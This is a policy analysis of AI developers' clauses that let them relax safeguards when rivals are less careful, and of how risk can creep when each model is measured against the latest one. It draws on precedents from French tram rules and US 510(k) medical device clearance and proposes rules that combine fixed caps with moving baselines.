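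Some of these assumptions fit AI developers better than others. Cutting safety does make a developer faster if it means skipping a long pause or security strong enough to stop foreign intelligence services. But a filter against questions about pathogens takes money and staff time and hardly delays the next model. The present market also isn't winner-takes-all, since several companies sell comparable models. The winner-takes-all assumption may fit better if AI starts to automate AI research and a small lead grows quickly.

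In the Armstrong model, only the winner's safety matters. That assumption fits the risk of a single AI escaping control, but not the risk of misuse, because attackers can choose among models. The model's finding about information is also weak evidence against OpenAI's promise to disclose, because the finding concerns knowledge of rivals' skill, whereas OpenAI would share information about safeguards.

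The teams in these models can choose any level of safety, so they don't need a clause that lets them lower it. This suggests that a company under enough pressure will lower its standards with or without one. A clause makes that easier because the company can relax its safeguards without breaking a promise, while a minimum standard or a duty to announce the change makes it harder.

A clause that lets developers match a competitor's weaker safeguards could even discourage carelessness. A developer has less hope of gaining customers by cutting its safeguards if it knows that everyone else will follow. But a newcomer with no reputation to protect may not care, and the public is less safe once the others cut theirs too. In a 2022 model of voluntary agreements, Han and colleagues got good results from penalties aimed at developers that had broken their promises, which don't require the others to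 weaken their safeguards.

In a comment on his own post *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger argued that if a single project is very likely to kill everyone, including its developers, the company behind it probably has little reason to go ahead. The situation then resembles a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but settles for less if they doubt that the others will. A company that publicly relaxes its safeguards gives its competitors more reason for that doubt.

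In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object more generally to using a race to justify weaker limits. They note that American researchers devised the first limits on nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people, a risk he thought comparable to those people accept every day. He didn't base the figure on how safe Soviet reactors were. The parallel is loose, because the superpowers were racing to build weapons while Starr's limit was for power stations, and Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military AI. Still, the example shows that a country can set an absolute limit while it has a dangerous rival.

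### Risk creep

Standards can also slip without a careless newcomer. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task with the most helpful model available. A rule lets each new model raise that chance by up to 3 percentage points over the best model already available, and every developer uses the full allowance.

| Release | Novice's chance of success | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the original 2% |
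|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 17% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 32% | 3 points | 30 points |

All ten releases pass. If the baseline had stayed at 2%, the second release would have exceeded the same allowance. No developer has broken the rule or misreported anything, and if ten different companies made the releases, each could truthfully say it had added only three points.

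A floor like OpenAI's doesn't prevent this. If every developer keeps a filter that stops 80 of 100 dangerous requests, none has become less protective than the others. But as the models improve, the 20 requests that get through do more harm.

This happens faster with more developers. One company that released two models a year would take five years to reach 32%. Five companies that each released two a year, and measured each model against the latest one, would take one year. Krueger gives a similar example in *marginal risk is bs*, in which ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month and the total rises by 10%.

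For misuse, this works only if the companies release their models one after another. If five companies released models on the same day and measured them all against the 2% baseline, the novice's best option would rise only to 5%, because the novice needs only one good model. For accidents, the harm from all five would add up, because each model would harm its own users.

A developer can also get past the rule by taking smaller steps. A model that raised the novice's chance from 2% to 11% would fail because it adds nine points, but three successive models at 5%, 8% and 11% would all pass. Krueger notes that one could instead limit how fast a developer may add risk, but says he hasn't seen anyone propose this. Under such a limit, a developer would gain nothing by splitting a large step into small ones. The limit would only slow the creep, since an industry-wide allowance of three points a year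 would still let the chance rise from 2% to 32% in ten years.

Very small steps may not show up in tests. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, some of its tests had a margin of error of several percentage points. A model that was one point more dangerous than the last could easily look the same, but twelve such updates in a year would add twelve points. A safety margin would help, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers often leave one out when they apply their thresholds. Developers also tend to judge each kind of risk separately under their frameworks, so a model could become slightly riskier in biology, hacking and autonomy and still pass in all three.

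It also matters whether a rule states the allowed increase in absolute or relative terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the rule let each model raise the novice's chance by half instead of by three percentage points, the chance would go from 2% to 34% in seven releases. The first release would add one point and the seventh more than eleven.

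*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially as companies release more models each year. With a fixed allowance of three points, total risk would grow exponentially only if the number of releases did. The paper also recommends that developers never justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one, because they can't withdraw either release.

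Leaving a company's own models out of the baseline would help only a little. A company far ahead of its rivals would have to stop three percentage points above the best rival. But two companies could still take turns raising the baseline for each other, with one reaching 5%, the other 8%, and the first then reaching 11%.

### Does a low position make a model safe?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues for a moving baseline, with developers matching their precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would get standardised evaluations, and one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

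This directs scarce testing resources to the newest dangers. However, a model can fall behind the best models while remaining just as dangerous. Suppose the best closed models give a novice a 10% chance of success today and 30% in two years. An open-weight model that gives a 10% chance would need standardised evaluations today but only light checks in two years, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. Lighter checks would be reasonable if defences had improved or if attackers could freely use the stronger models. But the stronger models' safeguards may prevent such use, in which case the open-weight model could still be an attacker's best option.

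Creep also affects company rules differently. Meta and Microsoft consider existing tools when deciding whether a model is dangerous at all, so as those tools improve, a more dangerous model can stay below the threshold. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology prevents this, so creep can occur only when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards should be. If it judges "overall risk" against the present situation each time, it could approve several adjustments that it would not have approved together.

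### Chen and Alaga on pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, contains the most direct warning about creep. They distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The name "pre-AI" is slightly misleading, because their example is the technology of 2023, when capable chatbots were already on the market, but it matters more that this baseline stays fixed.

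Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' published frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. In the example above, the developer of the fifth model could correctly report an increase of either 3 points or 15. A reader who didn't know the baseline couldn't tell whether the developer had added a little to a small risk or to a large one.

They then argue that as developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe because it adds little risk beyond earlier models, while the combined risk from AI development becomes unacceptable. This could happen without anyone being reckless or any developer lowering its safeguards.

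Chen and Alaga make three recommendations:

- Developers should state clearly whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline.
- They should be more open about the factors that contribute to risk.
- They should prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first is easy, and it would make creep visible if developers also reported both figures. The last is much harder, because someone has to decide what level is unacceptable and notice when the industry reaches it. A company can reduce its own contribution to the creep, but it can't withdraw a rival's model. Chen and Alaga don't ask developers to abandon post-AI baselines, so a company could follow their advice on reporting and still contribute to the creep.

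### Whether disclosure and floors are enough

The Frontier Model Forum warned in its 2025 report that small increases in risk could compound into "significant risk growth", and that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everybody. The warning carries some weight because the Forum's members include the companies whose rules it concerns. The report did not settle how to balance this danger against the drawbacks of a fixed baseline.

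It mentions one approach, in which developers keep their standards at least "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. How well this would work depends on what the baseline means. If it means the weakest developer's standards, A and B from the earlier example could drop to 30.

If the baseline is the average, standards fall almost as far, but more slowly. With three developers at 90, 80 and 30, the average is about 67, so the top two could both drop to 67. The new average would be 54, which would let them drop again. After four rounds they would be at about 41 and still approaching 30. A standard based on the median would hold at 80, as long as most developers stayed there.

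Disclosure can slow a decline in safety standards by making it embarrassing. Williams and colleagues expect that companies that lower their safeguards could lose public trust and provoke a backlash against the industry, though they think this would be less immediate if risk rose gradually. Disclosure is therefore a better defence against a sudden drop in standards than against a gradual decline, in which no single announcement is alarming. An announcement would also give competitors evidence for relaxing their own safeguards. A minimum standard would limit how far they could go, but only for competitors that had one.

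### Whether rivals have already lowered standards

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused companies of racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting how dangerous it was. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions and that it had been eroding its promises "little by little".

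Tegmark's statement is more about the race to build AI than about how the clause works. It doesn't address the floor, which OpenAI says it included to avoid a race to the bottom. Marcus's description of gradual erosion could be right even if OpenAI never uses the clause, because the company can also weaken its promises by rewriting them.

The same update also made changes unrelated to careless rivals. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and it no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. But an anonymous safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to test before release and that OpenAI could reasonably address it through its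 terms of service.

OpenAI had also previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than "medium" risk, whereas the new framework allowed it to release "High" models with adequate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

Each explanation implies a different pattern of changes. If companies were mainly learning more about the risks, they would likely tighten some rules and relax others, and cite evidence that matches the changes. If commercial pressure were the cause, they would likely relax rules that are expensive or about to delay a product, regardless of their rivals' safeguards. If a marginal-risk clause were the cause, the relaxation would likely follow a particular rival's release and, under OpenAI's clause, also come with an announcement.

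There are examples of the first two patterns but no clear case of the last. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it. This looks like a response to cost or feasibility, although the company said the change reflected which threats it considered relevant. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. No developer has publicly cited a named rival's weak safeguards as its reason for weakening its own.

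Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is the best evidence that pressure from rivals has lowered a safety standard. Competition clearly contributed to the rewrite, though the company had other reasons too. But Anthropic replaced the policy, and the clause it already had played no visible part.

### Developers that tightened their safeguards

Competitor baselines have not always worn safety standards down. Google DeepMind removed the sentence that made its whole framework depend on what other developers did. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without knowing whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, even though its policy then contained a clause about less careful rivals. Six days later, DeepSeek released the poorly guarded R1-0528, and Anthropic kept its protections.

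That shows a company can add a burdensome safeguard while a well-known competitor offers almost none, but it isn't a strong test of the clause, because nobody had shown that R1-0528 was capable enough to trigger it. In July 2025, OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had set an example by then, so competitors may sometimes raise each other's standards.

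These cases mostly concern filters and monitoring, which a company can usually add without losing its place in the market. Race models would predict that a company like Anthropic would keep such protections but make its pauses depend on rivals, because a developer that pauses loses its lead.

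## What happened when other industries judged new products against old ones?

Railway engineers and medical device makers compared new products with existing ones long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. French rules for trams and metros use the comparison to keep safety from declining. An American rule for medical devices has let manufacturers sell implants never tested in clinical trials.

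### GAMAB and the French tram

The European railway principle GAMAB takes its name from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to overall safety, so a designer can accept a weaker component if something else makes up for it.

French law applies a version of the principle, GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), to metros, trams and some minor railways. Under a 2017 decree, anyone who builds or modifies such a system must make it at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as comparable systems elsewhere, and must allow for advances in good practice. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the state agency for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to do this.

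The builder of a tram line must first follow any binding technical rules. Beyond those, it can follow recognised standards, compare the line with an existing one, or analyse the risks from scratch. The guide reserves the comparison for cases where no relevant standard exists, and the existing system must meet several conditions:

- It has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect.
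- It does a similar job in similar conditions, so builders compare trams with trams and metros with metros.
- State inspectors accept it as a reference. They accept a foreign system more readily if an independent, accredited body has assessed it.

The builder then lists every difference between the two systems and deals with any that would reduce safety. It must also list how today's standards differ from those the older system followed, and either close or justify each gap.

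This last step can raise the level of safety over time. Suppose a tram from 2010 has doors that met the rules at the time, and a later standard calls for better detection of trapped passengers. A new tram modelled on the 2010 one needs the better doors, unless the builder can justify leaving them out. The next builder can then use the improved tram as its reference.

STRMTG also doesn't let a builder open a new system just because it is as safe as one with an unsatisfactory safety record. A builder can't offset a higher risk of derailment by reducing the number of pedestrians hit. It also can't take credit for passengers who would otherwise have travelled by road, because a tram could be far more dangerous than other trams and still be safer than driving. The agency expects that allowing such credit would inevitably make future systems less safe. It has since published a guide to applying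 the principle to automated road transport, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025).

### Relative and absolute limits on railway risk

The EU's common method for assessing changes to railways offers the same three routes. The second is comparison with a reference system, which Global Railway Review equates with GAMAB. In *Is it safe enough?*, Van Veen (2014) points out that the method assumes the current situation is safe. He thinks this is true of western European railways, where serious accidents are very rare, but doubts it will automatically remain true as the systems become more complex.

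Railway engineers use an absolute criterion called minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. It starts from the death rate from disease and other internal causes among older children, the age group in which that rate is lowest. A new technical system may add only a small fraction of that rate. The limit stays the same however safe existing trains are.

Either kind of limit can be the stricter one. Suppose MEM allowed a certain type of railway to cause five deaths a year. If existing railways of that type cause one death a year, GAMAB limits a new railway to the same number, while MEM would allow five times as many. If existing railways cause twenty, GAMAB allows twenty, while MEM would allow only five.

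The EU method also has an absolute criterion for technical systems whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe. According to van Veen, a company need not reduce the risk further if such failures happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. For a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, the limit allows one failure every 200 years. If the fleet doubles, it allows one every 100 years, so total risk can grow even under an absolute limit if that limit is set per operating hour.

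Comparison is attractive partly because nobody can verify such a small number directly. Van Veen doubts that testing would reveal even a failure rate of one in a million, and notes that estimates for completely new technology rest largely on educated guesses. But two years of good service don't prove much about rare disasters either. Twenty trams that each run 5,000 hours a year complete 200,000 hours in two years. A fault that causes a disaster once every 67,000 hours on average would have a 5% chance of causing none in that time.

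### How medical devices came to form chains

In the United States, a manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk medical devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. This route is called 510(k). High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval instead, which requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

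The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA requested, describes how the 510(k) route developed. When Congress created it in 1976, manufacturers compared new devices with ones already on the market, which the FDA had generally never reviewed. Expert panels sorted those older devices into risk classes by type but didn't assess individual products. In 1990, Congress also let manufacturers use newer devices for comparison, including ones cleared through 510(k). A manufacturer could now compare device C with device B, which had been cleared by comparison with device A, even if nobody had ever assessed A.

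A new medical device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the older device it is compared with. If its technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety. The FDA passed 99.5% of the applications with new technology that it decided between 2005 and 2007, finding those devices "substantially equivalent" to their predicates, according to the Institute of Medicine.

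The manufacturer can also choose a weak predicate. If three devices of the same type are legally on sale and fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of patients, a manufacturer whose new device fails in 8% can compare it with the worst of the three. The French rules make this harder, because the reference system must have a good record and the new system must take account of current standards.

Researchers call the gradual drift along such chains "predicate creep", similar to what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep in AI. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 product categories, including freezing instruments, an operating table accessory and a surgical sponge. Manufacturers had developed this complex robot partly by combining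 features of simpler tools.

This shows how far a chain of comparisons can get from the original product, but a change of product category isn't evidence of danger. Lefkovich and Rothenberg accept that laboratory testing usually controls the risk of small changes, but outsiders often can't check those tests. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated the 1976 law, and the FDA's database had no summary for another six. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none of the three contained clinical data.

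### Metal-on-metal hips

According to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013), the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, had 95 devices in its ancestry. It combined a large metal ball with a metal cup, and DePuy justified different features by citing different earlier devices, called predicates. Some predicates for the large ball came from partial hip replacements, which have no metal cup, so the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage. An earlier implant with a metal-lined cup had a much smaller ball and a layer of plastic inside the cup.

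None of these predecessors could show how the whole combination would perform in patients, and DePuy didn't have to test it in a clinical trial. The metal surfaces turned out to shed particles into the body. The rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times that for traditional ones, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

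The warning came from records of patient outcomes. Australia's joint replacement registry reported high rates of repeat surgery for ASR implants in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty* notes that DePuy recalled the implants in 2010, after the registry for England and Wales had also found unexpectedly high rates.

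French tram builders may also cite several references, but STRMTG tells them to use as few as possible and to examine with particular care how the parts interact. STRMTG doesn't accept proof that each part is safe as proof that the whole system is safe.

### Devices descended from recalled ones

Manufacturers can seek FDA clearance for a new medical device by comparing it to an older one, called a predicate. According to UCSF, they can still use a recalled device as a predicate if its maker withdrew it voluntarily, the FDA didn't order its removal, and no court found that the maker had misbranded it.

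In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (JAMA, 2023), Kadakia and colleagues studied all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to later have a Class I recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 11.4, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

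This doesn't prove that citing a recalled predicate causes the later recall. The two devices may share a manufacturer or a faulty component, in which case both might have failed whichever predicate the manufacturer had cited. Class I recalls are also rare. At this ratio, if an ordinary device had a 1% chance of one, a device with a recalled predicate would have a 6.4% chance.

Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the newer device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. A ban on citing recalled devices would have missed most of these cases. To catch them, the FDA would have had to re-examine the newer devices each time a predicate was recalled. The EU Code requires something similar when a safe reference model loses its status, though it gives the provider six months.

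A second JAMA study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), looked at other features of predicates. MedTech Dive reports that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled themselves, while devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. One plausible explanation is that an older predicate's flaws have had more time to emerge, which is also an argument for France's two-year rule.

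### The defence of 510(k)

Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the second study, still supports the route. She says it "energizes innovation and competition" and wants the FDA to add guidance on risky predicates, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023). The Institute of Medicine found no way to tell whether the route had helped or hindered innovation.

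Supporters can also point out that serious recalls are rare. Nearly all the devices that the FDA reviews are 510(k) devices, which helps explain the large share of recalls that critics often cite. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) corrected for this by following every device that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017.

| | Cleared through 510(k) | Premarket approval |
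|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| With a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After adjusting for medical specialty and time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that approved devices were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of cleared devices. Premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices, such as implanted pacemakers, and manufacturers often have to monitor them more closely after approval, so the higher rate doesn't show that comparison is a safer test than a clinical trial. The figures do show that most cleared devices never have a serious recall. But recalls depend on somebody noticing and reporting a fault, so they probably understate the harm.

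The Institute of Medicine similarly saw no public-health crisis, and thought the long use of older devices gave some confidence in them. But it concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real test of safety as long as equivalence to any previously cleared device was enough for clearance. It advised against spending more on the process and recommended that Congress eventually replace it with a system that assesses devices before and after they go on sale.

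Congress has not replaced it. In 2023, the FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* proposed that manufacturers choose better predicates, preferably ones without a design-related recall. The advice would not be binding, and an FDA agenda from around the start of 2026 still listed it as "under construction". The agency has also created an alternative route that relies on performance standards instead of predicates, according to Medtech Insight's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers on the first JAMA study, told Medical Xpress (2023) that only Congress could stop manufacturers from citing recalled devices.

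### Pathogens that other laboratories already study

Williams and colleagues mention the biosecurity practice of asking how much risk one more laboratory adds. This is the closest precedent for taking into account what others are already doing, and it helps to decide whether the work should go ahead at all. Biosafety rules generally set the precautions separately, based on how dangerous the pathogen and the planned experiments are, so a new laboratory can't leave out air filters just because another laboratory has none.

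### What makes a comparison protective

The French and American rules both compare new products with older ones, but they have different requirements for the older product and different consequences if it turns out to be unsafe. The clauses that let AI companies take their rivals into account differ from both.

| | French trams and metros | US medical devices | AI companies' clauses on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
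| Is the reference acceptable? | It needs a good record, and the new system must take account of current standards | Legal sale is usually enough | The company cites the rival because its safeguards are weak |
| Who chooses it? | The builder proposes it and state inspectors must accept it | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | The company |
| What if it proves unsafe? | Builders can no longer rely on it | Manufacturers can still cite it after a voluntary recall | This can strengthen the case for relaxing safeguards |
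| Who can see the whole chain? | State inspectors review each system's safety file | The FDA, but it judges each device against its predicates | Usually nobody |

The most important difference is that a tram builder or device maker claims its product is as good as something people already accept, while a company using a clause like OpenAI's claims that its rival lacks comparable safeguards. Under the French rules, that lack would disqualify the rival as a reference. The EU Code is closer to the French approach, but it lets providers cite older models that nobody assessed under the Code, much as Congress let device makers cite devices from before 1976.

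The American experience also suggests that a regulator needs a duty to review accumulated changes, as well as information about each one. The FDA received an application for every device in the chain, but the law required it to compare each one with its predicates. It had no general duty to assess whether the latest device was still acceptable after decades of small changes.

### How AI differs

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is fair for accidents but less so for misuse, because attackers can switch to another model. This gives AI developers a reason to consider their rivals that tram builders lack, since a tram's brakes work even if another city's are faulty.

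In other respects, comparison is harder to justify for AI. A regulator can at least ask whether a new hip implant does the same job as an old one, because hip implants have one intended use, but no single comparison covers all the uses of a general-purpose model.

Experience is also less informative with AI. Surgeons put the same implant into thousands of patients, and registries can count how many need another operation. Nobody can compile such a registry for AI-assisted biological attacks, because they are too rare and attackers try to hide them. France's two-year rule would be hard to adopt too. If a frontier developer waited two years for a rival's model to build up a record, it would then be comparing that model with a much more capable one of its own.

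## Can one rule combine an absolute limit with a moving baseline?

An absolute limit and a competitor baseline can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. An absolute limit bars a developer from offering a model that is too dangerous, even if somebody else already offers one, while a competitor baseline allows it if the model adds little to the existing danger. The French tram rules largely avoid this conflict by requiring the system used for comparison to be acceptable, which rules out a careless competitor.

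No published proposal seems to resolve the conflict completely. Williams and colleagues promised later briefs on what industry and governments could do about competitor baselines, but GovAI's page for the first brief listed none as of June 2026. In their 2026 paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues ask how developers can keep risk measurements comparable while still revealing a build-up of risk across the industry, but they deliberately offer no solution. Company policies, older industries and recent proposals do provide several parts of a solution.

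### When the two tests disagree

Suppose a rule contains a cap and a step. Under the cap, developers may not offer a model if novices using it complete a dangerous task more than 10% of the time. Under the step, a new model may not raise that success rate by more than 3 percentage points over the rate with the best model already available. These numbers are invented. Both limits apply to models with their safeguards on, so a developer can meet either one by adding safeguards.

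If developers release models at 2%, 5% and 8% in turn, every release passes. A further increase of three percentage points would put the next model at 11%, which is within the margin allowed over existing models but above the 10% cap. Its developer would have to strengthen the safeguards until the model is at 10% or below.

Now suppose a rival that ignores the rule already offers a model at 15%. The comparison would permit anything up to 18%, but the cap is still 10%. A new model at 16% would add only one point, yet it would be well over the cap. Whoever writes the rule has to decide in advance which test takes priority.

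| Best model already available | New model | Increase | Step of 3 points | Cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 7 points | Fails | Passes |
| 8% | 10% | 2 points | Passes | Passes |
| 8% | 11% | 3 points | Passes | Fails |
| 15% | 16% | 1 point | Passes | Fails |
| 15% | 9% | None | Passes | Passes |

Developers could release all five models if passing either test were enough, but only the two that pass every column if both tests were required. A rule that accepts either test is weaker than each test alone, because a developer can choose the easier one. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause both work roughly this way, since a company that doesn't meet its usual standard can argue instead that it adds little risk.

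The cap in this example applies to each model separately. A cap on what a novice can do with the best model anywhere would already be exceeded at 15%, and other developers couldn't change that by being careful. But a cap on each model doesn't limit the total harm from accidents, which would still add up across ten companies that all complied.

### Choosing the number

A developer doesn't need to know the total risk from AI to apply such a cap. If a novice succeeds 2% of the time with the tools available in a fixed year, allowing an increase of 8 percentage points over that baseline amounts to a cap of 10%. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology could therefore become a cap if the company specified the largest increase it would accept. The company would still need to review that figure occasionally, because twice as many attackers would cause twice as much harm at the same success rate.

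A fixed baseline can also fail if a developer excludes a risk before applying the baseline. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Meta consider a risk only if it is "net new" and meets other criteria. If a company judged what is new against its rivals' current models, it could leave out a whole category of risk. The memo recommends that developers that define risk as marginal state their baseline and tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm.

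Other industries set absolute limits in numbers. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. AI developers mostly describe a catastrophic scenario in words, so readers can't tell whether the biology and hacking thresholds represent the same level of risk, or how far a comparison with rivals has moved either threshold.

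Several groups want developers to settle more of this in advance. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards and responses that the developer specifies beforehand. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state a maximum risk, because a developer that doesn't still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Google DeepMind make its thresholds measurable and arrange them in tiers of risk. These proposals concern safety frameworks in general, but a number published in advance is also harder for a company to abandon when a careless rival appears.

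Who sets the cap matters, because a company that sets its own can raise it. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. OpenAI seems to accept the same principle for AI, since its June 2026 document *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that representative government, rather than private companies alone, should decide how society manages frontier risks. The thresholds report in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series similarly concludes that developers can't determine acceptable risk without public debate.

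The cap also needs a safety margin. If tests can be wrong by three points in either direction, a developer should stop at a measured 7%, since the true figure could be 10%. Without a margin, a model that tests just under the cap has a good chance of being over it.

### Using the comparison below the cap

Britain's nuclear industry already combines a firm limit with a more flexible judgment. According to Ziosi and colleagues' paper on open problems, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these figures, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

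An AI rule could have the same three zones. Suppose a novice's success rate is unacceptable above 10% and needs no further reduction below 1%. A developer whose model stands at 5% wants to drop an expensive filter, which would raise the rate to 6%. It argues that the filter achieves little because attackers can use a rival's model, with which novices succeed 15% of the time. An assessor could accept this argument because 6% is still under the 10% limit, but the developer couldn't use it to justify going to 12%.

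This is probably the simplest way to give each test a role. The comparison helps to decide whether a further safeguard is worth adding, and the cap limits how much the developer can conclude from the comparison. But every careless newcomer would give developers a reason to move closer to 10%, and many might settle just below it. The cap therefore has to be low enough for the public to tolerate that level from many models for years, and a cap designed as an emergency limit would be too high.

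A rule could also require the step test below the cap. This would prevent a jump from 2% to 9% in a single release and give defenders time to learn from the models in between. But several quick releases would also reach 9%, so the step test adds much less protection than the cap.

Another approach is to restrict which models a developer may use for comparison. The EU Code requires a safe reference model, and medical device makers outside the 510(k) system follow a similar principle. Ziosi and colleagues explain in a 2025 memo that the international standard ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse a similar device's risk analysis only after systematically evaluating how the differences could lead to hazards. They found it unclear whether AI developers do this when they rely on similar models.

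In the example, a rival at 15% would be over the cap and couldn't serve as a reference. If the best acceptable model was at 8%, a step of 3 points would permit 11%. That new model would also be over the cap, so no later developer could use it as a reference. Even without a cap on new models, a series of releases could never go beyond 13%. But this rule would remove the reason for having a marginal-risk clause, because companies could no longer cite careless rivals. Somebody would also have to judge whether each reference was acceptable.

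### Conditions on relaxing safeguards

A rule could instead let developers cite careless rivals, but with conditions. OpenAI's floor is one such condition, and would hold the developer just under 15% in the example. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is a better model for a floor, because its strength doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

Permission to relax safeguards could also expire. Suppose the developer has relaxed its safeguards to 12% because of the rival at 15%. The rival then repairs its filter and drops to 4%, which leaves the developer with the most dangerous model on the market. Under an expiry rule, the developer's permission would end when the rival fixed or withdrew its model. It would also end after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the developer produced new evidence. The EU Code has a similar rule for a reference model that loses its status, but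 with a six-month grace period.

Regular renewal would be useful even if the rival changed nothing. Stelling and colleagues note that better supporting software and new methods of attack can make existing safeguards inadequate even when a model's own capabilities have stayed the same. An old comparison may therefore be wrong about both models. Renewal requires repeated testing, and the developer must keep its old filters working so that it can switch them back on. An expiry rule is useless for a developer that has released its weights.

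The remaining condition is outside confirmation. Williams and colleagues think both sudden and gradual drops in standards are more plausible if no public body can monitor total risk or intervene. A rule could require a developer to notify a regulator, submit its evidence about the rival, and wait for an independent body to confirm that evidence before relaxing any safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to this by making emergency exceptions subject to consultation with government authorities.

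Several arrangements from 2026 could help to provide this confirmation:

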